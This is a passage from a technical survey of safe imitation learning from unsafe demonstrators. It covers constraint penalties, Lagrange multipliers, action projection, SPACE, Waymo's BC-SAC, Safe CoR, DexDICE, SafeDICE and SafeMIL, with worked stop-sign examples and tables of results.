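where y is what the learner's sensors show. A state counts as safe if some sequence of actions from it still completes the task without a violation. One extra network predicts the next state and another estimates whether it is safe, both from data that DAgger collects. The safety labels come from the outcomes of runs. All states on a successful run are safe. States on a failed run count as unsafe, unless they lie in the middle of nearby states already known to be safe.

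In a simulated race driven from camera images, the policy with this penalty completed 50 laps in a row within about 80 rounds of training. The version without it never completed more than 10 in a row. The safer policy was slower than the demonstrator, though, averaging 5.67 seconds a lap against 4.81. Cao and colleagues stopped training when test performance peaked, because it varied a lot from round to round.

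### A multiplier that finds the weight

The designer usually knows the budget and not the weight. A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that training adjusts to meet the budget. The problem becomes

min_π max_{w ≥ 0} { KL(π ‖ π_D) + w (J_C(π) − h) }

and after each round of training the weight changes by

w ← max(0, w + α (J_C(π) − h))

where α is a step size. The weight rises while the learner is over budget and falls while it is under.

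For the 30% driver with h = 5, suppose α = 0.04 and the learner adapts fully to each new weight. The weight starts at 0, and the learner rolls through 30 signs per trip. This is 25 above h, so the weight rises to 1.0, which reduces the rolls to 13.6. The next two weights are about 1.3 and 1.5, with 10.0 and 8.4 rolls, and the weight settles at the 2.1 found above. Someone with a different driver or loss could run the same procedure without working out a new weight.

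With α = 0.2, the first update raises the weight to 5. The learner then rolls through only 0.3 signs per trip, far fewer than the budget allows, and the weight takes many rounds to come back down. A real learner also takes time to adjust to each new weight, which can make both oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* describes how these oscillations cause violations during training. It borrows a remedy from control engineering, making the update also depend on the size of the current excess and how fast the excess is changing.

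If some policy meets the budget and training converges to the solution, the multiplier guarantees that J_C is at most h. The guarantee applies only to the average over trips, and it doesn't cover the policies the learner runs during training.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Prescribed Safety Performance Imitation Learning From a Single Expert Dataset*, added a multiplier to GAIL. Their Lagrangian GAIL solves

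min_π max_{D, w ≥ 0} { E_π[log D] + E_{π_D}[log(1 − D)] + w (J_C(π) − h) − λH(π) }

in two alternating stages. The first updates the discriminator as usual. The second updates the policy by reinforcement learning, with the weighted constraint cost added to the discriminator's cost. One set of recordings can therefore yield policies for several different budgets. Cheng and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move among hazards.

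Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, later ran Lagrangian GAIL as a rival to their own methods. They used six Safety Gym tasks and six tasks with simulated bodies, where the cost was for excessive speed, force or contact. Each learner had ten demonstration runs. Plain GAIL went over the demonstrator's average constraint cost on all 12 tasks and Lagrangian GAIL on eight. Five of the tasks show how much the results varied:

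| Task | Demonstrator's cost | GAIL's excess cost | Lagrangian GAIL's excess cost | GAIL's share of demonstrator's reward | Lagrangian GAIL's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 547.5 | 392.1 | 1.1 | 95% | 52% |
| Ant | 653.2 | 242.3 | 0 | 96% | 77% |
| Humanoid | 206.6 | 73.5 | 0 | 123% | 86% |
| Car, reach a goal | 45.2 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 74% | 72% |
| Point robot, reach a goal | 51.1 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 95% | 95% |

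The multiplier removed almost all of the largest excesses but reduced task reward, and it did not help on the point robot. The eight failures are also slightly worse than they look, because Shao and colleagues set Lagrangian GAIL's budget at 90% of the cost of the lowest-cost demonstration. A learner above the demonstrator's average was therefore even further above its own budget.

These demonstrators were trained with constrained reinforcement learning and had costs close to the budgets. The stop-sign driver is six times over budget. That case is probably harder, and the comparison doesn't test it.

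Shao and colleagues' methods take the demonstrator's own average cost as the budget, which for the stop-sign driver would allow 30 rolls per trip. That makes sense only when the demonstrator complies with the constraint, as in the work of Papadopoulos and Vouros. Their Lagrangian method has no explicit cost function. One of Shao and colleagues' methods is attractively simple if the designer sets the budget instead. It has no multiplier, and each update improves the imitation if the learner is within budget and reduces the constraint cost if not. This method exceeded the budget on five of the 12 tasks, by at most 4.7, while Lagrangian GAIL's largest excess was 13.3.

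### Projection onto safe actions

A car travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres from a stop line, has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder to stop in time. If the policy proposes 2.0, the nearest safe action is 2.5. If it proposes 3.0, nothing needs to change. This replacement is called projection:

Π(a) = the action in the safe set C(s) that is closest to a

Projection requires more knowledge than the other two procedures. A penalty only requires scoring what has already happened, but projection requires knowing which actions are safe in each state, which means predicting their results. For the stop line, the formula for stopping distance is enough to make that prediction.

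Whereas SPACE projects whole policies, the methods here project single actions, which suits a hard constraint.

The simplest way to use a known constraint is to correct the recordings so that they satisfy it, then clone them. This would work if the network fit the corrected labels perfectly. But a corrected label often lies exactly on the edge of the safe set, so even though the network no longer copies the demonstrator's violation, a small error in the wrong direction can cause a new one. If the braking label is 2.5 and the network outputs 2.4, the car stops 0.8 metres past the line.

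Another option is to penalise the squared distance from the safe set, but this has a bias. Suppose the driver crosses the line at 10 km/h and the only safe speed is zero. Minimising ½(v − 10)² + ½wv² gives v = 10/(1 + w), so the learner still crosses at 0.9 km/h with a weight of 10. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, proved a general version. If the imitation loss would still fall by leaving the safe set, no finite weight on a squared penalty gives the best safe policy. (A penalty proportional to v itself would reach zero in this example once w was 10, but the designer would again have to find that weight.)

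Cao and Borrelli keep the two aims apart by alternating between them:

1. Take one ordinary imitation step towards the demonstrator's actions.
2. For each training state, compute the network's current action and its projection.
3. Take a step that moves the network's actions towards these projections.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, with more repeats as training goes on, then return to step 1.

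The finished network acts alone, with no safety filter checking it.

Their analysis assumes convex safe sets and exact projections. It also assumes that each update moves the actions roughly as intended. Let κ₁ and κ₂ be the relative errors of the imitation and safety steps, where 0 is perfect, and let d be the distance from the demonstrator's actions to the nearest safe ones. As training continues, the actions on the training states approach the safe set, and their distance from the best safe imitation is eventually at most

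d (κ₁ + κ₂) / (1 − κ₁ − κ₂)

provided that κ₁ + κ₂ is below 1. With errors of 10% each, this is a quarter of d. The guarantee covers only the states in the training data, so covariate shift can still take the learner somewhere that it doesn't apply.

Cao and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated racing car. The demonstrator was a planning program that left the track or spun round in about a quarter of its episodes, each lasting up to 12 laps. All the learners below used DAgger.

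| Policy | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Imitation alone | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of corrected actions | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10, extra safety steps | 5.7% | 5.192 |
| Fixed penalty, best single weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Multiplier | 12.8% to 15.6% | 5.178 to 5.201 |
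| Alternating steps, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Alternating steps cut the share of episodes with violations from 15% to 1% with no loss of speed. That was about a sixth of the share under the best fixed penalty. The alternating method's weight, which only scales the safety steps, was also easier to choose, and both of the larger values, 10 and 100, worked well. With the fixed penalty, raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 made the car slower and less safe.

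Part of the gap between the two methods at weight 10 comes from a difference in the amount of computation. Giving the fixed penalty as many safety steps as the alternating method lowered its result from 20.7% to 5.7%. The two methods also used different optimisers for the safety steps, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of alternation.

The theory doesn't explain the result, because its condition on κ₁ + κ₂ fails. Only 6% to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps needed a correction, but all states share one network, so around nine-tenths of the change from those steps was to states that needed none. This puts κ₂ at roughly 0.94 or more.

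The improvement seems to have come from the data. Cao and Borrelli trained a fresh policy by cloning alone on the final dataset from a run with alternating steps. That policy had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for a policy cloned from the dataset of an ordinary DAgger run. The safety steps apparently led the learner into states where the demonstrator's labels were safer. A designer with a fixed set of recordings can't benefit in this way, so there is less reason to expect the same improvement without DAgger.

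One can also make the projection a permanent part of the policy. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* adds a layer to the GAIL policy that maps every action to a safe one. According to its analysis, imitation error grows linearly with the length of the run if the layer is present during training, but can grow with the square of the length if the designer adds the layer only afterwards. A later section covers layers that stay active during deployment.

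### Constraints that cannot all hold

If imitation conflicts with one constraint, the learner can satisfy the constraint by imitating less closely. A conflict between two constraints can be harder to resolve. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. The car must brake at 3.3 m/s² to stop in time, but a comfort rule limits acceleration in any direction to 2.5 m/s². No policy satisfies both rules, so the amount by which the policy breaks them never reaches zero, and an ordinary multiplier keeps rising. Andrews and colleagues cite an earlier cloning method that set a minimum on the expected reward. Its developers had warned that training became unstable when the learner couldn't reach that minimum.

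The learner most needs examples of emergency stops, so dropping the awkward recordings would be a mistake. Andrews and colleagues instead rank the constraints. They give each constraint its own multiplier and penalty, and shrink the penalty on the less important one relative to the other as training proceeds. They prove that training converges to a policy that satisfies the important constraint exactly, violates the other as little as possible, and imitates the demonstrator as well as those two requirements allow. The proof assumes that the problem is convex and that the important constraint can be satisfied on its own. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem is only a guide in practice.

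In their toy experiment, the more important constraint required a car at speed v to brake at v²/(2d) or more for a pedestrian at distance d, and the other limited total acceleration to 2.5 m/s². The demonstrator braked at 2 to 3 m/s² and collided in 18% of runs. With the constraints ranked, the learner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, so a true rate above about 0.15% is unlikely. With equal priority, it collided in 14% of runs and broke both constraints to some extent. A designer who gives the two constraints equal priority therefore accepts some collisions in exchange for gentler braking, probably without intending to.

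### Violations missing from the cost function

These procedures correct only violations of constraints the designer has specified. If the stop-sign driver also fails to give way at pedestrian crossings, and C penalizes only rolls, the imitation loss will still train the learner to do the same at crossings. A multiplier won't correct this because failing to give way doesn't increase C, and projection won't change the action because it is in the safe set.

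The highway penalties covered collisions, leaving the road and hard braking, but not following too closely. With the penalties, the policies' time gaps to the car in front became more like the human drivers' gaps. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted this because they were building realistic traffic for simulations. If the goal had been a safe car and the humans had been tailgating, the penalised policies would have copied the violation more accurately.

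An incomplete cost function can make the learner more dangerous than the demonstrator. When Andrews and colleagues kept the acceleration limit but left out the pedestrian rule, the learner obeyed the limit, so it couldn't brake hard enough and collided in 31% of runs.

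## Using an unsafe demonstrator as a guide for reinforcement learning

The methods in the previous section depend on the demonstrator throughout training, because the recordings are their only source of information about the task. If the designer can also write down a task reward, such as how soon the car arrives, the learner can discover good behaviour by trial and error. It can then follow the demonstrator early on and stop later.

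An unsafe demonstrator is still useful, because a learner with no prior experience has to discover danger by encountering it. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) notes that such a learner will probably violate its constraints while exploring. It can also become too cautious, as in one of the paper's examples, where penalties for early failures led the learner to avoid the water but never complete its task. Demonstrations can supply some of the missing experience. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) uses a small set of them with the constraint cost recorded at each step, so the learner has information about violations before it acts.

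### The three steps of SPACE

SPACE, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, stands for Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration. It adds a third quantity to the usual reward and constraint cost, the learner's expected total divergence from the demonstrator:

J_D(π) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t KL(π(s_t) ‖ π_D(s_t)) ]

The aim is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ h and J_D(π) ≤ h_D, where h_D limits how far the learner may stray from the demonstrator. The budget h is fixed, but h_D changes during training. Each round starts by running the current policy, then updates it in three steps:

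1. Improve the task reward with one TRPO update, which keeps the new policy within a trust region around the current one.
2. If the result is further than h_D from the demonstrator, move it to the nearest policy within that distance.
3. If the result exceeds the constraint budget, move it to the nearest policy that meets the budget.

Steps 2 and 3 can conflict when the demonstrator is unsafe. For example, if the driver rolls at random through 30% of 100 stop signs and γ = 1, a learner that rolls through 5% has a divergence from the driver of 0.05 log(0.05/0.3) + 0.95 log(0.95/0.7) ≈ 0.20 per sign, or 20 per trip. If h_D is 5, the safest policy within that distance of the driver still rolls through about 16 signs. No policy satisfies both limits, so step 2 moves the learner towards the driver and step 3 moves it away again.

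The published code makes this conflict slightly worse. Exact projections are impractical for neural networks, so Yang and colleagues use linear approximations. To save computation, they also calculate step 3's correction from the result of step 1, then add it to step 2's correction. Suppose step 1 gives a policy with 8 rolls per trip and step 2 adds 3 by moving it towards the driver. A projection from there would remove 6 rolls and reach the budget of 5. The combined update removes only the 3 needed after step 1, so the policy ends at 8. With an unsafe demonstrator, the update can therefore miss the budget for as long as step 2 keeps moving the policy towards the demonstrator.

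### When to let go of the demonstrator

SPACE starts with a small h_D and increases it whenever the constraint cost has risen or the task reward has fallen since the previous round:

h_D ← h_D + v(J_C − h)²

where v is a positive constant. A rising constraint cost suggests that the demonstrator is drawing the learner out of budget. A larger h_D widens the region around the demonstrator until it overlaps with the policies that meet the budget. A falling reward suggests that the demonstrator is a poor guide to the task, so the learner needs more freedom to explore.

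The size of the increase depends only on the gap between J_C and h, even when a fall in reward triggers it. A learner whose cost exactly equals its budget therefore gets no extra freedom, however bad the demonstrator's advice. Because the gap is squared, a learner under budget gets the same increase as one over budget by the same amount, which helps when the demonstrator is safe but slow.

Yang and colleagues set v to 10 and found that its value made little difference. But in the stop-sign example, this setting would raise h_D by 10 × 11² = 1,210 for a learner with 16 rolls. Even a policy that rolls through every sign has a divergence of only 120 from the driver, so a single increase would remove the limit. With v = 0.1, h_D would rise by 12 to about 17, still short of the 20 needed. It's therefore worth checking v against the scale of the constraint cost.

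A lemma in the paper states that increasing h_D by an amount of order (J_C − h)² makes the two regions overlap. The proof only gives a lower bound on the distance from the demonstrator to a policy on the edge of the budget, so it shows that h_D must grow by at least some amount, but not that this amount is enough. Yang and colleagues also say that h_D may never grow enough for the region to contain the best policy.

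The convergence theorem for SPACE covers a simplified problem with two fixed, convex sets of policy parameters that overlap. With suitable step sizes, SPACE comes within ε of a stationary point, where small permitted changes no longer improve the reward appreciably. The number of rounds this takes is proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε can take four times as many rounds. The sets are generally not convex for a neural network, and a stationary point need not be the best policy.

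Neither result keeps the learner within budget during training. Yang and colleagues criticised earlier methods for not ensuring this in every episode, but they acknowledge in their appendix that SPACE's learner still violates the constraint as it experiments.

A designer who starts with a safe policy can get a guarantee during training. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that their method, SOOPER, meets the budget in every episode with high probability. Before each action, SOOPER adds the constraint cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if a known cautious policy takes over afterwards. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. The proof assumes that this policy meets the budget itself, which rules out the stop-sign driver, because handing over to that driver at the first sign would still lead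 to about 30 rolls.

### How well SPACE worked

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five simulated tasks, with five random seeds each:

| Task | Reward for | Constraint on |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collecting green apples | Collecting red apples |
| Circle | Moving fast round a wide circle | Leaving a narrower safe area |
| Grid | Fast traffic through a road network | Lights staying red for over 7 seconds |
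| Bottleneck | High traffic flow through a merge | Human-driven cars staying slow for over 10 seconds |
| Car racing | Covering the track quickly | Braking more than 5 times |

The experiments used three grades of demonstrator, all trained policies. One had almost no constraint cost but a low reward, one exceeded the cost budget, and one was close to it. The demonstrator for car racing was a human, who played for 20 minutes with instructions to stay in the lane but was not told about the braking limit. The policy trained on these recordings earned a reward of only about 5, far too little to solve the task.

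Yang and colleagues compared SPACE with two constrained reinforcement learning methods, CPO and PCPO, each with an added imitation term whose weight was either fixed or reduced over time. They also tested PCPO without a demonstrator. On average, they report 10 times fewer violations and 40% more reward for SPACE than for the other methods. In car racing, SPACE reached a reward of 40 with a third as many violations as PCPO without a demonstrator, the best of the other methods. In the gather and circle tasks, SPACE stayed within the safety budget even when the demonstrator far exceeded it.

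In the circle task with a four-legged robot, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward with an adaptive h_D as with a fixed one, because the demonstrator was a poor guide in that task. In the gather task with a simpler robot, the two versions earned the same reward.

The appendix makes SPACE's advantage over the other methods look less consistent. On the gather and circle tasks, the methods with a fading imitation weight did about as well as SPACE or slightly better, so SPACE's lead over them comes mainly from the traffic and racing tasks. A designer who already has a working constrained method could reasonably add a fading imitation weight before trying SPACE.

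Neither the main text nor the appendix compares SPACE with DAgger or GAIL experimentally. The argument that those methods may violate the constraint is sound for the reasons given earlier, but the experiments don't measure how much safer SPACE is. Such a comparison would also be uneven, since DAgger and GAIL receive neither the reward nor the constraint cost.

### Imitation with a safety reward at Waymo

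Waymo, the self-driving car company, divided the work differently. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used human recordings to teach the driving task and a reward only for safety. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behavioural cloning with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and maximises

E_π [ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ] + λ E_D [ log π(a | s) ]

where E_D is the average over the recorded pairs and λ sets the weight on imitation. R is zero if the car is at least a metre from other vehicles and from the road edge, and it becomes negative as the car gets closer. It is really a fixed penalty of the kind described in the previous section. The imitation term applies only to recorded states, so the safety reward has more influence in unfamiliar ones. Unlike SPACE, BC-SAC has no rule for leaving the demonstrator behind.

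The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A classifier ranked the scenes by how likely an existing Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss. Lu and colleagues got the best results by training on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure below is any scene in which the car collided or left the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver:

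| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL, a variant of GAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| SAC alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC had over 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, the best imitation method. Across all scenes, MGAIL did slightly better, but the difference is within the variation between seeds. BC-SAC covered less ground, and some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe, while a large one made performance worse.

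They also sorted 40 failures from each method by type. BC-SAC had half as many side-swipes as MGAIL (8 against 16) and left the road twice instead of eight times. But it had seven collisions from moving into another lane, while MGAIL had none. In another 15 of its failures, compared with six of MGAIL's, it departed from the recorded drive and was hit by replayed cars that could not react to it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) addresses this problem by counting at-fault collisions separately. An imitation model trained on ten minutes of human driving collided in 32% of its replayed scenes and was at fault in 25%.

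The Waymo results mostly concern violations the learner adds, since the human drivers rarely crashed or left the road. R doesn't cover stop signs or other traffic rules, so the learner would still copy a driver's habit of rolling through stop signs.

Later systems use a similar combination. *ReCogDrive* (2025) first trains a planner to imitate human paths, then improves it using a simulator that scores it on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and comfort. Before the second stage, the planner matched the recorded paths closely but still often collided or left the road.

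### A fast demonstrator and a safe one

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies*, a project page for SPACE, gives the example of a learner with two driving instructors. One is a former race car driver who drives aggressively, and the other is a former school bus driver who is inefficiently cautious. SPACE learns from one instructor at a time, but the two have complementary strengths.

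In *Safe CoR*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024) added an ordinary imitation term to SDAC, a constrained reinforcement learning method, in a simulated task with a cost limit of 25. Without a demonstrator, SDAC's final policy had a cost of 24.5. Imitating only a fast, unsafe demonstrator raised this to 31.2, with almost no gain in reward, but reduced total violations during training by about 20%. An unsafe demonstrator can therefore make training safer but the final policy less safe, which is a good reason to reduce its influence as training goes on.

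Their own method, Safe CoR, uses both demonstrators. It computes a score between 0 and 1, called the constraint reward, which is above 0.5 when the learner's state is closer to the fast demonstrator's states than to the safe one's. With J_S for the expected total of this score, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) + 0.1 J_S(π) subject to J_C(π) + 0.01 J_S(π) ≤ h

The agent therefore earns extra reward for resembling the fast demonstrator, but doing so uses some of the budget. In the task above, this reduced SDAC's cost to 21.7 and raised its reward from 17.5 to 19.3.

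The score is a crude measure of resemblance. It uses the learner's root-mean-square distance to all of a demonstrator's states, which depends only on the spread of those states and the learner's distance from their average. If a demonstrator sometimes passes an obstacle on one side and sometimes on the other, the average, where this distance is smallest, may lie inside the obstacle.

Kwon and colleagues also added the score to three constrained methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The demonstrators were two trained policies:

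| Policy | Violations per episode | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | 25.6 | 97% |
| Safe demonstrator | 9.1 | 62% |
| OffTRC | 23.3 | 94% |
| OffTRC with Safe CoR | 8.9 | 93% |
| CPO | 16.0 | 94% |
| CPO with Safe CoR | 13.7 | 98% |
| SDAC | 22.4 | 17% |
| SDAC with Safe CoR | 21.9 | 2% |

OffTRC improved the most, with about as few violations as the safe demonstrator and nearly the success rate of the fast one. SDAC, which already performed poorly, got worse and almost never reached its destination. Waymo's BC-SAC had only 5.6 violations but never reached the destination. A human driver in the same simulator always arrived and had no violations, so a better demonstrator than the two used was available.

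The paper's headline figures, 39% better performance and 88% fewer violations, come from SDAC on a real wheeled robot. SDAC's cost fell from 112.5 to 58.1, still more than twice the limit of 25. The CPO result on the same robot is more useful to a designer who must meet a cost limit. CPO's cost fell from 36.2 to 12.6, its violations fell from 19.3 to zero, and its reward nearly doubled.

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses two demonstrators and no reward or cost labels during training, but someone still has to collect or select fast runs and safe runs. Like behavioural cloning, its method works entirely from recordings, including a larger set of unlabelled runs that shows how the system responds to other actions.

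DexDICE matches the fast demonstrator's occupancy measure as closely as possible, using only state-action pairs that the safe demonstrator might also produce:

min_π KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_fast) subject to ρ_π(s, a) = 0 wherever ρ_safe(s, a) = 0

with the occupancy measures rescaled to sum to 1. How often the safe demonstrator takes an action doesn't matter, as long as it sometimes does. Suppose a fast driver rolls through 30% of stop signs, stops briefly at 65% and waits for a long time at 5%. A cautious driver stops briefly at 10% and waits at 90%. Minimising the sum of the divergences from both drivers gives a learner that never rolls but waits at 45% of signs. DexDICE's ideal policy also never rolls, and it waits at only 7%.

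One classifier estimates which pairs are typical of the safe runs, and another does the same for the fast runs. DexDICE uses the classifiers' scores to weight the unlabelled data, then clones it. Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an ideal policy restricted to the estimated safe pairs never enters the unsafe region. The proof assumes that everything the safe demonstrator does is safe and that the first classifier is accurate enough. The proof doesn't cover the cloned policy, which gives every action some probability.

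They tested DexDICE on 38 simulated tasks with ten fast runs, ten safe runs and a large unlabelled set. It stayed within the cost limit on 31 tasks, and on 19 it had the highest or joint-highest reward among the methods that met the limit. Cloning the fast runs met the limit on only five. A method that matched both demonstrators' distributions met it on 32 but was best on only nine. FISOR, which trains on the true rewards and costs, met the limit on 34 but with noticeably lower reward. This is a reason to use cost labels when reliable ones are available.

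Seo and colleagues also trained a mobile robot on an operator's joystick runs, of which ten were labelled aggressive, ten were labelled conservative and 94 were unlabelled. In ten trials, the robot always reached its goal without coming too close to an obstacle, taking 16.9 seconds on average. A policy cloned from the conservative runs took 36.0 seconds and succeeded eight times. Ten trials are too few to establish a low failure rate, since a robot that fails one time in four would succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

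DexDICE needs the two demonstrators' behavior to overlap. It performed poorly with only two safe runs, and when only 5% of the fast runs were safe. If the fast driver rolls through every stop sign and the cautious driver always stops, the fast driver never takes a permitted action at a sign. The divergence is then infinite for every permitted policy, so the objective cannot rank them.

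## Learning an unknown constraint from good and bad examples

The stop-sign rule is easy to turn into a constraint cost, but other rules are harder to write down. A passenger may notice that a driver crowds cyclists, but few passengers could state the rule in terms of speed, distance and road width. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) gives toxic conversation and surgical robotics as further examples, and points out that labelling a whole run as bad is easier than assigning a cost to every step. Bad runs also accumulate without anyone planning it, for instance as recordings of accidents or chatbot replies that users report.

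If some bad runs have been labelled, a designer can train a model to find what distinguishes them from the rest. With only good runs and a known task reward, the designer can look for actions that would have earned more reward but that the demonstrator didn't take. The examples below use stop signs to keep the arithmetic simple, but in them nobody has written the rule down.

### Subtracting bad runs from a mixture

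Suppose a fleet operator has thousands of unlabelled trips, each with 100 stop signs. Drivers who always stop made 60% of the trips, and drivers who roll through 30% of signs at random made the other 40%. A supervisor has labelled a few more trips by the second kind of driver as non-preferred. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the labelled behaviour from the unlabelled set and imitates what is left.

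Let ρ_U, ρ_N and ρ_P be the occupancy measures of the unlabelled runs, the non-preferred runs and the unknown preferred runs, each rescaled to sum to 1. SafeDICE assumes that the unlabelled set is a mixture of the other two,

ρ_U = (1 − α) ρ_P + α ρ_N

where α is the share of bad runs. Solving for ρ_P gives the learner's target:

min_π KL( ρ_π ‖ (ρ_U − α ρ_N) / (1 − α) )

In the fleet, α is 0.4, and the unlabelled drivers roll through 12% of signs and stop at 88%. Subtracting 0.4 times the labelled behaviour removes 12 points of rolling and 28 points of stopping. This leaves no rolls and 60 points of stops, so the target policy always stops. Most of what the labelled drivers did was lawful, but the subtraction doesn't teach the learner to avoid stopping, because the unlabelled set contains more stops than the subtraction removes.

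Jang and colleagues advise against the more obvious approach of pushing the learner as far as possible from the non-preferred runs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit, so this part of the objective can grow until it outweighs the rest.

The operator doesn't know α, so SafeDICE uses the largest value that leaves no negative frequencies:

α̂ = min ρ_U(s, a) / ρ_N(s, a), over all pairs of state and action

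The ratio is 0.12/0.30 = 0.4 for rolling and 0.88/0.70 ≈ 1.26 for stopping, so α̂ = 0.4, the correct value. The estimate is exact whenever bad drivers do something that good drivers never do. If the careful drivers rolled through 6% of signs, α̂ would be too high, at 0.52, and the target policy would still never roll. With exact ratios, the method therefore errs towards removing too much.

Jang and colleagues bound the resulting error in ρ_P, measured by total variation distance, at ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the smallest ratio of ρ_P to ρ_N. Their proof has a sign error and the correct bound is ε, but the two bounds are almost equal when ε is small. A bigger concern is that α̂ depends on the single lowest ratio and a discriminator has to estimate the ratios, so one overconfident output can make α̂ too low. With α̂ = 0.2, the fleet's target policy would roll through 7.5% of signs, which is over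 a budget of 5 per trip.

Once it has α̂, SafeDICE weights each unlabelled state-action pair, taking into account where the action leads. It then trains a policy by weighted behaviour cloning on the unlabelled data, without having to interact with the environment.

Jang and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. For each one they trained a policy that took the constraint cost into account and another that ignored it, then mixed runs from both into an unlabelled set of 2,000 (5,000 for Cartpole). Reward below is on a normalised scale:

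| Task | Labelled runs | Cost of safe runs | Clone's cost | SafeDICE's cost | Clone's reward | SafeDICE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 80 | 72.0 | 184.4 | 154.9 | 100.2 | 99.9 |
| Walker | 10 | 56.1 | 152.3 | 68.9 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 97.0 | 178.1 | 148.2 | 100.2 | 99.7 |
| Goal | 50 | 13.8 | 51.5 | 39.5 | 94.1 | 92.0 |
| Button | 50 | 12.1 | 98.2 | 70.7 | 88.6 | 71.5 |

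On Walker, SafeDICE needed only ten labelled runs to close 87% of the gap between the clone's cost and that of the safe runs. On the other four tasks it closed between 26% and 37% of the gap, so those learners were safer than a clone but still far from safe. The loss of reward on Button is unsurprising because the safe runs there earned less than half as much reward as the unsafe ones.

SafeDICE had a lower cost than COptiDICE on Walker, Goal and Button, even though COptiDICE, a constrained reinforcement learning method that trains on recordings, had the true rewards and costs. But COptiDICE isn't a demanding baseline, since its cost on Button was 111.1, higher than the plain clone's.

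These tests suited SafeDICE because the unlabelled runs came from one safe policy and one unsafe one. If every driver in the fleet rolled through 30% of signs, ρ_U would equal ρ_N and α̂ would be 1, leaving SafeDICE nothing to imitate.

### Step-level costs from labels on whole runs

SafeMIL learns a cost function ĉ(s, a), with values between 0 and 1, from the same kind of data. It uses multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of examples and not to the individual examples. Training repeats four steps:

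1. Draw K runs at random from the non-preferred set and K from the unlabelled set. Each group is called a bag.
2. Score each bag by the average learned cost of its runs, Score(B) = (1/K) Σ_τ Σ_t γ^t ĉ(s_t, a_t), where τ ranges over the runs in the bag.
3. Adjust ĉ so that the non-preferred bag B_N scores higher than the unlabelled bag B_U, by reducing −log [ e^Score(B_N) / (e^Score(B_N) + e^Score(B_U)) ].
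4. Clone the unlabelled runs, giving each one the weight exp(−Σ_t γ^t ĉ(s_t, a_t) / β), where β sets how quickly the weight falls as the cost rises.

In the fleet, a labelled trip averages 30 rolls and 70 stops, and an unlabelled trip averages 12 rolls and 88 stops. With γ = 1, the gap between their scores is 18 ĉ(roll) − 18 ĉ(stop), so training can widen it only by raising ĉ(roll) or lowering ĉ(stop). This is how ĉ comes to identify the steps at fault, even though the supervisor labelled only whole trips. If ĉ reaches 1 for a roll and 0 for a stop, then with β = 0.5 a clean trip has a weight of 1 and a trip with one roll has a weight of 0.14, so the policy learns almost entirely from clean trips.

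The method compares bags of runs because a single unlabelled run may be bad. If only 20% of the unlabelled runs are safe, a single draw is unsafe four times out of five, and comparing it with a labelled run gives no useful information. A bag of 16 contains at least one safe run 97% of the time. Assuming that bad runs all have about the same cost, Burnwal and colleagues prove that the non-preferred bag has the higher cost with at least roughly this probability. In their experiments, they used bags of 128 and cut the runs into segments of 5 or 10 steps. Many segments of a bad run are harmless, but averaging over a large bag compensates for this.

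ĉ picks up whatever is more common in the labelled runs, which may not be what the supervisor objected to. If the supervisor mostly reviewed trips made at night, driving in the dark would acquire a cost as well. Nor does ĉ measure severity. A slow roll and a collision could both have a cost close to 1, so a designer can't simply carry over a budget of five rolls to the learned cost.

The tests used six simulated tasks, with 50 labelled and 200 unlabelled runs for each. In three of them, a simulated body had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. In the others, a point robot had to circle an area, reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. One rival was a variant of T-REX, which learns to score unlabelled runs above labelled ones and then clones according to the scores. The costs below are relative to a COptiDICE policy trained with the true rewards and costs, and a reward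 of 1 equals that policy's reward:

| Task | Cloning | SafeDICE | T-REX variant | SafeMIL | SafeMIL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
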